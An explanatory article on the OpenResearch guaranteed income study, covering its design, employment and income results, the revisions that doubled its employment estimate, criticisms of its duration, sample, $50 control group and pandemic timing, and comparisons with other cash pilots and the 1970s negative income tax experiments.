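# The OpenResearch guaranteed income study: criticisms of its method and the authors' responses

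## What the study did, what it found and how it was read

A guaranteed income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. A universal basic income (UBI) goes to everyone and is meant to be permanent. No country has yet fully adopted a UBI, according to *Why the effects of a guaranteed income on income and employment* (2026), a post on an economics blog, so the evidence comes mostly from smaller trials. The OpenResearch study, among the largest of these, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while 2,000 similar people got $50 a month.

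The people who got $1,000 worked somewhat less than the others. Commentators disagree about whether that matters and about the study's external validity, which is how far its results apply to people, places, periods or policies other than those studied.

### Design and funding

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded the nonprofit lab OpenResearch, as The 19th (2024), a US news outlet, reported. He wanted the study because he expected AI to replace jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The university reports that OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, and that two US government agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, gave research grants. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for 36 months comes to $36 million, and paying 2,000 people $50 a month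 over the same period adds $3.6 million, for a total of $39.6 million.

OpenResearch operates independently of Altman and OpenAI, according to Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs*. The team also published results less positive than many supporters of basic income had hoped for, which is some evidence that the funding did not influence the findings.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's design and its results for work and earnings. The figures below come from the paper's latest revision, dated January 2026, unless marked with another date.

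Participants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than 300% of the federal poverty level. The organizers left out anyone on federal disability benefits or in subsidized housing, because the cash could have made them lose that support. Most participants (87%) had answered a mailer offering "$50 or more" a month. The researchers chose 3,000 eligible applicants by a lottery weighted to include enough Black, Hispanic and white participants and enough people below the poverty line. The average participant was 30 and lived in a household of three with an income of about $29,900. At the start, 58% had a job and 57% lived with children. According to Pathways to Work, a US government database of research on employment programs, 32% had a disability.

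Enrollment ran from October 2019 to October 2020. Everyone who joined received $50 a month from the start and answered monthly surveys. By the time the larger payments began, the researchers knew a good deal about each person and had seen who tended to drop out early.

For a second lottery, the researchers sorted participants into groups of three with similar backgrounds and randomly picked one from each group to receive $1,000 a month. The other two stayed on $50 a month, partly to keep them answering surveys. All participants knew that the payments would last three years, and nobody had to take part in the research to keep the money.

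Interviewers from the University of Michigan questioned participants before the large payments began, and again after about 18 and 30 months. Response rates in the two later rounds were 97% and 96%, which is high for a study this long. Participants also filled in online surveys and used a phone app to log each activity over whole days. The main estimates give the 30-month interviews 70% of the weight and the 18-month interviews 30%, as the authors had registered in advance.

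For jobs and wages, the researchers also used state unemployment insurance records, which contain the pay that employers report for most workers every quarter. These records do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they miss some contract and gig work. The researchers could use them only for participants who had consented and whom they could match to the records.

Economists care about this design because it comes close to isolating the income effect, the change in how much people work when they have more money but an extra hour of work pays the same. Most US welfare benefits shrink as earnings rise, so they also produce a substitution effect, in which people change how much they work because an extra hour pays less. The $1,000 did not shrink with earnings, so any reduction in work it caused came from recipients having more money.

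### Results

The table gives the main estimates. Income figures exclude the study's own payments. A standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move an estimate, and as a rule of thumb the true effect lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Outcome | Average in the $50 group | Effect of the $1,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed (state records and surveys pooled) | 63% | −4.1 percentage points | 1.7 |
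| Participant's hours of work per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Participant's and partner's hours per week | 40.7 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| Participant's wages per year (pooled) | $22,000 | −$1,600 | $900 |
| Household income per year (one survey question) | $48,200 | −$4,300 | $1,000 |
| Household spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 | $49 |

The two income figures that people usually quote, a fall of $1,800 a year for the participant and $3,200 for the household, are not in the table because the authors calculated both by adjusting other estimates. For the individual figure, they added small declines in self-employment, gig and other income, about $200 in all, to the $1,600 fall in wages. For the household figure, they started with the $4,300 loss estimated from participants' single-number answers for the whole household's income. When participants gave a single number for their own income, the estimated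 loss was $2,400, a third more than the authors' preferred $1,800. The authors assumed that the household answers overstated the loss in the same proportion, and scaled $4,300 down to $3,200. Neither adjusted figure has its own standard error, and both are rough because of the errors in the estimates behind them.

*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, a later paper by Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026), offers a partial check. It estimated that the income of the other people in the household fell by about $1,700 a year, close to the $1,400 difference between $3,200 and $1,800. It also found that partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job.

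Dividing these losses by the extra money gives the marginal propensity to earn, the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. The $1,800 loss in the participant's own income therefore comes to 16 cents for each extra dollar, and the $3,200 loss in household income to 28 cents. These figures hold if recipients saved none of the money. If they saved $5,000 over the three years, the most the authors consider plausible, they would have used less of the money and the ratios would rise to about 18 and 33 cents.

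People mostly used the time they no longer spent working to rest or socialize. In the phone diaries, paid work fell by about 1.4 hours a week, close to the survey figure, and leisure rose more than any other use of time. Time spent on childcare, exercise and self-improvement hardly changed, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even small increases.

Recipients held out a little longer for work but did not end up in better jobs, although many supporters had hoped that the cash would help them do so. The average spell without work grew by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to look for a job but applied to fewer. The researchers asked about 35 features of work, including benefits, stability and treatment by supervisors, and found no improvement overall. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients showed more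 interest in starting a business, but they did not clearly start more businesses or earn significantly more degrees.

Recipients' life satisfaction and mood improved in the first year, but the gains shrank in the second and had disappeared by the end of the study, so a one-year study would have reported a benefit.

Four companion papers cover health, household finances, children and political attitudes. Sarah Miller, one of the economists on the team, has posted their abstracts on her page *New Research*. Stress and food security improved a lot but only briefly, and physical health did not improve. Households spent at least $300 more a month. Their savings rose modestly, but their debt rose to match, so net worth barely changed. Parents spent more and reported supervising their children more closely, but they also reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children, and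 most school outcomes stayed the same. The money did not change political participation and mostly did not change political preferences, though there is some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

### Why the employment estimate doubled

Vivalt and colleagues released the first version of the employment paper in July 2024. It put the fall in employment at 2.0 percentage points and the loss of individual income at $1,500 a year. A revision online by May 2025 raised these estimates to 3.9 points and about $2,000, according to its abstract on EconPapers. The September 2025 revision kept the 3.9 points but lowered the income loss to $1,800. The most recent revision, from January 2026, puts the fall in employment at 4.1 points and leaves the income loss at $1,800. The paper's RePEc entry lists no journal version.

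The participants had not changed their behavior between versions, of course. The first version relied on surveys for jobs and pay; its administrative data covered only education and credit. Later versions add the state earnings records, and the two sources disagree about the size of the drop:

- surveys alone: 2.3 points (standard error 1.2)
- state records alone: 6.6 points (2.0)
- the pooled measure, which the authors prefer: 4.1 points (1.7)

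The pooled figure is not an average of the other two. It combines the result from the state records of the 1,907 people the researchers could match with the survey answers of the 370 or so who had not consented to share their records. It leaves out roughly 700 people who had consented but whom the researchers could not match. The method gives more weight to the more precise estimate. The published standard errors imply that the state records carry a little over 70% of the weight, so the estimate for the 370 must be somewhat above zero. The step down from 6.6 to 4.1 therefore comes from a small group whose result is very uncertain.

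The state records show a larger drop than the surveys. One possible reason is that recipients moved into gig or contract work that employers don't report, but answers to the survey questions about such work show no sign of this. Another is that the surveys are noisier. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that recipients overstated their work to interviewers because they had come to value work more and to think less of people who don't work.

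The best single estimate to use is a drop of 4.1 points, though the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about one point to about seven. Much commentary still relies on the first version. *Key Findings*, OpenResearch's summary for the public, reports that 72% of recipients were employed at the end, compared with 74% of the comparison group, and gives a loss of $1,500 a year.

### Three readings

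Advocates regard the cut in work as small and as something people chose for good reasons. Jesús Gerena runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that has distributed more than $210 million to over 200,000 households since 2020. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024) objected to coverage that treated the results as proof of old stereotypes about poor people. The size of the effect supports his argument. A fall of 1.3 hours a week is about 11 minutes a day, and in the third year recipients' households still had about $6,100 more than the comparison group, counting the payments.

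Recipients gave their reasons in interviews with the lab. One father halved his 50-hour work week to be with his four-year-old son. A mother left her job to homeschool three children. A woman with a brain injury, whose applications for disability benefits had failed, quit a warehouse job that was damaging her health. Another recipient took an entry-level job at lower pay and two years later was earning close to six figures. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* (Sherman, 2025) adds that participants in their twenties replaced most of their lost working time with education.

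These cases matter because an average can hide a great deal of good, but they are still individual stories. The diaries don't show more childcare, which they should if caregiving were the typical use of the time.

**Sceptics**, among them the economics writer Noah Smith and the New Zealand economist Eric Crampton, argue that the payments reduced work without producing the expected gains. Their best evidence is the precision of the disappointing results. The trial was large and kept nearly all its participants, so it can rule out even modest improvements in job quality and physical health. Economists and other forecasters had also expected better results. In forecasts that Vivalt and colleagues collected before the results were out, the median prediction was a fall in employment of half a percentage point, and the average prediction for hourly wages was a rise of 90 cents.

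The later revisions also favour the sceptics, since the drop in employment is now twice the size first reported. The blog post *Why the effects of a guaranteed income on income and employment* describes these results as unsurprising, because people with more money can afford to work less and some will.

The authors call the effect on work "moderate" and write that their results support "both sides of this debate". They agree with sceptics that earnings fell, that participants' partners also worked less, and that nothing the study measured made up for the lost production. But they do not treat the lost hours as pure waste. The program did not penalize work, so they infer from participants' choice to work less that "time away from work is something they prize highly". The government also lost little tax revenue, about 4 cents per dollar paid out. Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director,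 dismissed the demand for a verdict, telling The 19th that "asking if cash is good is kind of like saying, 'Is food good?'"

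## Whether three years, this sample and a $50 control group distort the result

A lottery decided who got $1,000 a month, so there is little doubt that the money caused the fall in work among these participants. The objections are about what the study compared. The payments had a known end date, the recipients were young and mostly poor, the comparison group also got cash, and the study began during a pandemic. Each of these could make the measured effect larger or smaller, some by much more than others.

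### Three years of payments

Critics of the study's length base their argument on lifetime wealth. At 3% interest, $12,000 a year for three years is worth about $34,000 today, while the same payment for forty years is worth about $277,000. Someone with an extra $34,000 can clear some debts or take a few months off but still needs a career. With $1,000 a month for life, they could choose low-paid work they enjoy or retire early.

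Eva Vivalt, one of the economists who ran the study, accepts much of this criticism. In a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *What effects does guaranteed income have on U.S. citizens?*, she said that people who know their payments will stop may use the time to prepare for a good job afterwards, and that they would have less reason to do so if the payments were permanent. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that a real UBI would also feel uncertain in its early years, because a new president might cancel it.

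In 1973, when the US government was testing negative income taxes (cash guarantees that shrink as earnings rise), the economist Charles Metcalf argued that temporary experiments mismeasure how such payments affect work. A temporary payment adds little to lifetime wealth, so the experiment understates the income effect. It also cuts the reward for work for only a few years, which encourages people to take time off while they lose less pay by doing so, and work more later. The experiment therefore overstates the substitution effect. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the estimated reduction in work could be too high or too low. The OpenResearch payments did not shrink with earnings, so only the first error applies. By Metcalf's reasoning, the study should understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work.

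That reasoning assumes that people plan over a lifetime and save most of a windfall, which economists call the permanent income hypothesis. Vivalt and colleagues tested it using a typical 30-year-old participant who expects to live to 80, with both the interest rate and the rate at which people discount the future set at 2.5% a year. Under those assumptions, the person uses the same amount every year, about 3.4% of the total, and saves about 90% of the money for after the payments end. Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, so they should have used only about $95 a month more, counting any earnings they gave up.

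Recipients behaved very differently from the model. It predicts that they would use about $1,140 a year for everything, but their own earnings alone fell by $1,800, and their households also spent at least $284 more a month. The model also predicts that they would finish with roughly $31,000 in savings, far above the authors' upper limit of $5,000. The authors suggest that recipients were too short of money to save, or that people think of a monthly payment as money for monthly bills. A very strong preference for the present would also explain the low savings.

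If people treat the money as ordinary income, the eight-to-one gap in lifetime value matters much less. Studies of lottery winners offer a check, because winners keep the prize permanently. In the two lottery studies that Vivalt and colleagues use for this comparison, American winners earned 43 cents less for each dollar that, according to the theory, they would use in a year, and Swedish winners earned 27 cents less. The OpenResearch figure for households is 28 cents. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a permanent payment would reduce earnings by about as much as the OpenResearch payments did, or by about 50% more. The comparison is rough because the lottery researchers had to assume how much winners saved.

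The saving test is less informative about jobs, because a lost job is harder to recover than a month's spending. Someone who spends every dollar may still keep a job they dislike because they will need it in year four. Recipients did look ahead when it came to work. They took more steps to find jobs in the final year, and the employment gap narrowed near the end. After the payments stopped, state records showed a smaller gap that was no longer statistically significant. People who return to work because the money is running out would presumably have stayed away longer if the payments had continued.

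Before that late narrowing, the effects had grown. By the authors' preferred measure, the loss of wages was about $370 a year around the 18-month interviews, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and $2,450 around the 30-month interviews. The fall in employment grew from about three percentage points to five. Recipients may have been gradually leaving the labor market or slowly finding other uses for their time, so a longer study might have found a larger effect.

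The three-year study therefore probably understates the response to a permanent payment, but by far less than a factor of eight. Some recipients may also have taken a course or a long break during the three years because the payments were temporary, when under a permanent payment they could have done so at any time. This would push the estimated response upward.

Critics also argue that a short trial cannot change norms. The researchers have no real answer to this, because they designed the study to keep participants apart. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, the analysis plan that Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues registered in advance, describes a cap of two participating households per census block and 20 per census tract. The cap made for a clean comparison by stopping participants from influencing one another, but it also meant that recipients lived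 among people who still had to work as much as before. The study therefore cannot show whether giving everyone the money would make not working more acceptable or lead people to admire those who used it to retrain.

### Who took part

The study's limits on age and income, and its exclusion of people on disability benefits or in subsidized housing, restrict whom the results describe.

Within these limits, the sample looks fairly typical. Vivalt and colleagues compared it with census data on eligible people nationwide, after adjusting that data to match the study's mix of incomes and county types.

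| | Study participants | Eligible US population, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 49% | 48% |
| Children at home | 57% | 58% |
| Household income | $29,900 | $30,600 |
| Female or other | 68% | 59% |
| College degree | 20% | 16% |
| Renting | 79% | 69% |

The adjustment obscures the fact that the study deliberately oversampled poor people and residents of large urban counties. A third of participants were below the poverty line, compared with 24% of eligible people nationally, and 53% lived in large urban counties, compared with 23% nationally.

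Census data also don't measure people's willingness to sign up. The organizers wrote to about 1.14 million addresses, and 38,823 people filled in the form, or roughly 3 per 100 addresses. They randomized the number of letters per address, which allows a crude test of whether eager volunteers respond differently to the money. Among people assigned one or two letters, the $1,000 reduced work by 1.8 hours a week. Among those assigned three or more, who probably included more reluctant joiners, it raised work by 1.2 hours, with a standard error of 1.6. If this pattern is real, the study overstates how much the money reduces work for the average eligible person, but the second group is so small that the pattern may well be due to chance.

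A universal payment would also reach people the study excluded, and the results are mixed on how they would respond. Better-off recipients seem to have cut back more when participants listed their income source by source. By that measure, those above the poverty line had lost $2,400 a year and those below it had gained $700. The largest US lottery study also found bigger cuts in work among people with higher incomes. But when participants gave a single figure for their own income, the poorer group had lost more, $3,400 against $2,100. The authors trust the itemized answers more, but the evidence is weak because the pattern reverses with the wording of the question.

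Employment fell by five points among people under 30 and rose by an insignificant one point among those aged 30 and over. If people in their forties behave like people in their thirties, a universal payment would reduce work by less than this study suggests. However, Vivalt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some older adults retired sooner when they got extra money, and nobody in this sample was close to retirement. Including people on disability benefits would probably shrink the average effect, because most of them do little paid work. There is no good way to combine these differences into a single estimate.

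The effect also seems to vary by state. Household income fell by $5,000 a year in Texas and $2,800 in Illinois. The authors mention Texas's lower living costs, thinner safety net and faster job growth as possible reasons. They had not planned this comparison in advance, but it is a reason not to apply a two-state average to the whole country.

#### Did only parents and the young work less?

The UBI advocate Scott Santens argues in *Did Sam Altman's Basic Income Experiment Succeed or Fail?* that the average drop in work is misleading because childless adults and people over 30 showed no significant drop. In his view, parents were swapping paid work for unpaid care, and many young people were swapping it for study.

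His evidence about parents comes from OpenResearch's 2024 results. Single parents who got the $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked 2.8 hours less a week, while the lab found no statistically significant effect on everyone else. But that second group includes couples with children, so the results don't compare parents with childless adults. The January 2026 paper does, and its results contradict his claim. Household income fell by $6,300 a year in homes without children and by $3,000 in homes with them. People without children also cut paid work by more in the phone diaries.

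Comparing subgroups also poses a statistical problem, which would remain even if these numbers had favored him. Each subgroup contains fewer people than the whole sample, so its estimate is less precise, and the difference between two subgroups is less precise still. If researchers split a sample into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about twice the standard error for the whole sample. For weekly hours, that is about 1.25 hours, so the halves would have to differ by about 2.5 hours, nearly double the study's entire effect, to stand out clearly from chance. The actual difference between participants under 30 and those aged 30 and over was 1.1 hours. A result can be significant in one group and insignificant in the other even when the effect is the same in both.

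Some differences between subgroups will look significant by chance because Vivalt and colleagues made so many comparisons. They split the sample by income, education, age, sex, state, children and method of recruitment, and looked at many outcomes for each. Their plan therefore labeled subgroup results exploratory by default, meaning that they can suggest ideas for later studies but should not settle arguments. The drop in employment among the under-30s is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The claim that childless people are the ones who stop working needs the same caution, since the researchers added that comparison after registering their plan.

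### The $50 control payment

The study compares $1,000 a month with $50 a month. If $50 also changes how much people work, the comparison misses part of the effect of the larger payment. The researchers raised this concern in their plan.

The researchers paid the control group $50 to keep people in the study. People who get nothing have little reason to answer surveys for three years, and Vivalt told Clearer Thinking that they might simply say "I'm never responding to your surveys." If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the control group is no longer comparable to the group receiving the larger payments.

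The $50 payment seems to have kept the control group responding. Response rates in the main interviews stayed above 95%, and the two groups' rates differed by only 1.7 percentage points at 18 months and 3.2 at 30 months. The gap was somewhat wider in the monthly online surveys (4.3 points in the third year) and the phone diaries (6.0 points on average).

Vivalt and colleagues used Lee bounds to test how much the difference in response rates could distort the results. They dropped the highest answers from the group with more responses until the response rates matched, then repeated the calculation, dropping the lowest answers instead. The estimated reduction in work ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 hours a week, compared with 1.3 in the main analysis. The 1.0-hour estimate is no longer statistically significant, but the range is narrow. State earnings records, which do not depend on survey responses,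 show a larger fall in employment than the surveys do.

Paying the control group seems to distort the result very little by comparison. An extra $950 a month reduced individual income by $1,800 a year. If the effect on work rises in proportion to the payment, $50 a month would reduce income by about $95 a year, roughly a tenth of the $900 standard error on the main wage estimate. The full effect of $1,000 a month compared with nothing would then be about $1,895 instead of $1,800. The loss of 16 cents per extra dollar would not change, because it is already calculated from the $950 difference.

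Proportionality is an assumption. Being in a study might change behavior in ways that have little to do with the size of the payment. For instance, regular questions about job search could prompt some people to look for a job. But both groups answered the surveys and earned money for doing so, so most of this should cancel out.

Vivalt and colleagues had another comparison in mind, between the $50 group and 5,266 other eligible applicants who had missed out in the first lottery but agreed to share their administrative records. These applicants got neither the monthly cash nor the follow-up surveys, so the comparison would show whether the payments and surveys together changed anything. It would answer the objection more directly than a calculation would, but the main text of the 2026 paper does not report it.

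A related worry is that people getting $50 knew that others were getting $1,000. Disappointment could make them drop out or rate their lives lower, and the lower ratings would make the $1,000 seem to improve well-being more than it did. At enrollment, staff told everyone that they would get "$50 or more" and that the amount would be random. They did not mention $1,000, partly because they did not want the chance of a large sum to pressure anyone into joining. The researchers put participants who knew each other in the same group.

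Vivalt told Clearer Thinking that the participants who got $50 "never realized that they were the control group". That is probably true of most of them, but it is a strong claim to make about 2,000 people over three years. Anyone told that the amounts were random could guess that somebody else was getting more. The high response rates suggest that resentment was not widespread.

### The pandemic

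The large payments began in November 2020. Santens places this near the peak of pandemic unemployment and stresses that employment then rose a great deal in both groups. But US unemployment had peaked in April 2020 and had fallen by more than half by November. A rise that both groups shared also cannot be an effect of the $1,000, which has to be measured by the gap in employment between them.

The pandemic does not bias the comparison, because it hit both groups alike and had begun before the second lottery took place. But it might make these three years unusual. Schools closed, some jobs became dangerous, and the government sent both groups large relief payments, which may have made an extra $1,000 matter less.

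The authors mainly defend the result by pointing to when the interviews took place. The 18-month interviews ran from April to August 2022 and the 30-month interviews from late March to August 2023, when vaccines were widely available, and the later round gets more weight. Pandemic disruption was worst in the first year, which these interviews do not cover. The effects on work were also weaker early on and grew as the pandemic faded. If the pandemic distorted the estimates, it more likely hid some of the reduction in work than created it.

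But this reply weakens part of the case about duration. The economy was recovering from the pandemic during the program, so the study cannot show whether the effects grew because of the recovery or because recipients had been on the program longer. If the recovery was the cause, the growth is not evidence that longer payments lead to larger cuts in work. The labor market of 2022 and 2023 was also unusual, with pay rising quickly for low-wage workers. People may be more willing to leave a job when they expect to find another easily, so the same payment might reduce work by less in a slump.

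The early boost to well-being, which later faded, is harder to interpret for the same reason. The authors think people got used to having more money, which fits other research on happiness. But $1,000 a month may also have been a greater comfort in 2021, when many people were worried about their health and jobs.

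## How the results compare with other pilots and the 1970s experiments

The OpenResearch study is one of more than a hundred recent US cash pilots, and advocates say that most of the others found no reduction in work. Eva Vivalt disagreed in Kelsey Piper's 2025 article for The Argument, *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*, where she said that "the larger and more credible studies" tend to find worse effects, while the press prefers to cover small pilots with good results. Two reviews published in 2026 reach opposite conclusions.

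In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 were randomized trials with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points across those 30 trials, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four that paid at least 500 people, including OpenResearch's. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that takes no official positions but is generally seen as conservative.

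The other review, the Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organization promotes guaranteed income and funded early pilots in Mississippi and California. It wants governments to abolish work requirements in public assistance and spend the money on cash payments.

### Why the two reviews disagree

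The biggest difference is that the Economic Security Project includes pilots that had no control group. It cites a Seattle pilot in which employment rose from 37% to 66% and a Saint Paul pilot in which it rose from 49% to 63%. But people who join a program while short of work often find some later anyway, and many of these pilots ran while the job market was recovering from the pandemic.

OpenResearch's data show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, reports that full-time work among the study's participants grew by more than 14 points and household income by almost $15,000, but the recipients gained slightly less than the comparison group. Without that group, the payments would have appeared to raise employment substantially.

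The Economic Security Project also emphasizes full-time work. In Ithaca, New York, it reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among recipients, while Corinth and Mayhew estimate that the program had no effect on whether recipients had any job. Both findings could be right, because recipients may have moved from part-time to full-time jobs or the control group may have made gains too. Even by the Economic Security Project's own count, full-time work increased substantially in just under 60% of the programs with relevant findings.

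A separate brief from the Economic Security Project, *Guaranteed Income and Employment in California* (2026), claims that the state's pilots show that cash increases employment. Corinth and Mayhew list five randomized trials in California. Employment rose by 10 percentage points in Oakland and 7 in Stockton, but fell by 7 in Alameda, 5 in Compton and 4 in Los Angeles. The Compton and Los Angeles trials are by far the largest of the five.

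Much of the disagreement among randomized trials comes from small samples. Their estimates of the effect on employment range from a fall of 18.9 percentage points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 in Denver, and half the trials paid 151 people or fewer. If a trial starts with 150 people in each group, about half of them employed, and loses 37% of participants to attrition, the average in these pilots, the standard error is about seven points. If the payments reduced employment by four points, more than a quarter of such trials would still show a rise.

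Chance alone should not push the average of many trials upward, though. The average result in the 26 smaller trials is a rise of 1.4 points, but the results vary so much that its standard error is about 1.8 points. The true average could be anywhere from a fall of two points to a rise of nearly five. Corinth and Mayhew also give every trial equal weight, so a pilot with 100 recipients counts as much as the Los Angeles pilot with 3,202. Weighting their results by the number of recipients changes the average from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 0.4.

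Attrition can also bias the results, and in one trial it reached 67%. If recipients without jobs stop answering surveys while jobless people in the control group continue, the payments will seem to raise employment. The opposite pattern would hide a real gain. Few of these pilots have administrative records that could be used to check for this bias. In the OpenResearch study, state records showed a larger fall in employment than the surveys did. If the same is true elsewhere, pilots that rely only on surveys understate the loss of work.

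Differing definitions of employment also make the results harder to compare. Some evaluators count people who do unpaid care at home as employed. Corinth and Mayhew removed them where they could, but the Baltimore report did not separate them, so its seven-point rise in employment may partly reflect unpaid care.

Landry's review is a useful check because it comes from the Jain Family Institute, which supports guaranteed income. He pooled four trials that met strict standards: OpenResearch, Baby's First Years, the Compton Pledge and Chelsea Eats. On average, the payments lowered employment by about 1.3 percentage points and work by about half an hour a week. He considers this too small to be a meaningful disincentive. But he wrote in December 2024, before the OpenResearch authors doubled their estimate, so the same calculation would now give a larger fall.

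### The larger trials and the German one

The table compares OpenResearch with five other trials. The US employment effects come from Corinth and Mayhew.

| Trial | Monthly payment | Length | Recipients | Still in the data | Effect on employment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's First Years (four US areas) | $333 | about 6 years | 400 | 95% | −1 |
| Compton Pledge (California) | $300–$720 | 2 years | 695 | 50% | −5 |
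| Chelsea Eats (Massachusetts) | $200–$400 | 9 months | 1,067 | 96% | +0.2 |
| BIG:LEAP (Los Angeles) | $1,000 | 1 year | 3,202 | 45% (both groups) | −4 |
| German trial | €1,200 | 3 years | 107 | 93% | −0.3 |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 3 years | 1,000 | 96% | −4.1 |

The differences shrink once the size of the payment is taken into account. OpenResearch recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group. If the effect on work is proportional to the money, the OpenResearch result predicts a fall of about 1.4 points in Baby's First Years, where the comparison group got $20 a month, and 1.3 points in Chelsea. Neither trial could reliably detect an effect that small, so their findings of no significant effect on work don't contradict the OpenResearch result. Vivalt and colleagues also calculate that mothers in Baby's First Years gave up about as much in earnings per dollar as OpenResearch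 participants did, assuming that neither group saved the money.

The studies' lengths and samples may also help explain why their results differ. Chelsea's researchers collected their data after only six months, and the effect on work in the OpenResearch study took longer to build up. Baby's First Years enrolled low-income women who had just given birth and paid them on a debit card labeled "4MyBaby", which may have encouraged them to treat the money as the child's.

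The Los Angeles pilot is the closest US match to the OpenResearch study in monthly payment, and its result is almost the same. But its researchers lost 55% of their sample, so the result is not strong support. The Compton result is harder to believe. Employment fell by five percentage points, but average hours did not fall, and recipients reported spending over $300 a month less than the control group. Landry calls the lower spending puzzling and says that a decline in work cannot explain it.

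*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial closest to OpenResearch's in length. A German charity paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and the researchers compared them with 1,580 people who got only small fees for answering surveys. Participants were aged 21 to 40, as in the OpenResearch study. Employment records showed almost no difference between the groups.

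The German estimate is too imprecise to contradict the American result. It is compatible with a change of up to five points in either direction, which includes the American fall of 4.1 points. The two estimates differ by 3.8 points, only about 1.3 times the standard error of that difference. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less in both trials, although the German figure could be due to chance.

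If the employment effects do differ, differences in the participants' jobs are a likely reason. The Germans lived alone and worked about 37 hours a week at the start. OpenResearch participants averaged 22 hours, and many had no job. Someone with a steady full-time job can cut back by going part-time. In the German records, full-time work fell by five percentage points and part-time work rose by three, though both changes could be due to chance. Someone who moves in and out of low-paid work can wait longer before taking the next job, which lowers the employment rate.

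### Piper's article and the replies

Piper had expected regular cash to make poor Americans visibly better off. In The Argument, she wrote that large randomized trials keep finding no lasting improvement in health, stress, employment or children's development. She still favors cash in emergencies and for groups such as pregnant women and victims of domestic violence. She thinks ending chronic poverty will also require better education, health care and housing.

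She also criticized how some organizations present their results. The Denver Basic Income Project, which paid homeless people, advertised that housing had improved in every payment group. By the end, 44% of those receiving $1,000 a month had found housing, compared with 43% of those receiving $50 a month.

Amy Castro, of the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Guaranteed Income Research, told Piper that $333 a month does not go far during a pandemic and high inflation. That may explain the results of Baby's First Years, but OpenResearch paid three times as much and the early benefits still faded. Castro also said that nobody tests other antipoverty programs this rigorously, which makes cash look worse by comparison. She is right, but that is no reason to doubt the trials.

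Sarah Miller, one of the OpenResearch economists, argued more convincingly that people use the money in different ways. One person buys a car, another takes a vacation and a third spends it on their children, so each may benefit without the average for any one outcome changing much. This could explain why the researchers found few lasting gains, but not why people worked less, since the researchers measured work in the same way for everyone.

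Stacia West, who directs the Pennsylvania center, distinguished general payments from cash timed to particular events in people's lives. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) similarly claims that cash has its largest effects during transitions such as a serious illness or the arrival of a child. If so, the evidence favors targeted payments over the broad guaranteed income that OpenResearch tested.

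Landry had already questioned the standard applied to cash programs, arguing that governments rarely expect social programs to pay for themselves and that relieving hardship is reason enough to give people money. One benefit he lists is that OpenResearch recipients' spending fluctuated 20% less.

### The negative income tax experiments

The US government ran four much older trials between 1968 and the early 1980s: in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. They tested negative income taxes, which follow this formula:

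payment = guarantee − reduction rate × earnings

With a guarantee of $1,000 a month and a reduction rate of 50%, a family earning $800 gets $600, and a family earning $2,000 gets nothing. Moffitt (1981) explains in *The Negative Income Tax* that both parts of the formula discourage work, the guarantee through the income effect and the reduction through the substitution effect. A simple comparison with a control group measures the two effects together.

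Burtless (1986), in *The Work Response*, averaged the results of the 1970s experiments. Husbands worked 7% fewer hours (119 a year), wives 17% fewer (93) and single mothers 17% fewer (133). The gap between men and women was much smaller in hours than in percentages because the women had worked less to begin with. OpenResearch participants worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, which is about 67 hours a year, or 4%. In Gary, Seattle and Denver, most of the fall in hours came from longer gaps between jobs, as the OpenResearch authors also found among their participants.

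One serious problem with these figures is misreporting. Families in the treatment group got larger payments if they hid some of their earnings, while control families had nothing to gain by hiding theirs. When analysts checked families' answers against state employment records, the fall in earnings in Gary disappeared, along with much of the fall in employment. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared, but the results for husbands and single mothers changed little.

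Attrition is the other problem. *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s* (Widerquist, 2024) reports that the New Jersey trial lost about 19% of its sample and the Gary trial lost 46%.

#### Three years against five

The Seattle and Denver experiments provide rare direct evidence on whether temporary payments understate the effect of longer ones. The organizers promised payments for three years to 71% of the families, for five years to 25% and for 20 years to the rest. Two years after enrollment, husbands in the three-year group were working about 7% fewer hours. Husbands in the five-year group eventually cut their hours by 13%, with the largest cuts in the third and fourth years.

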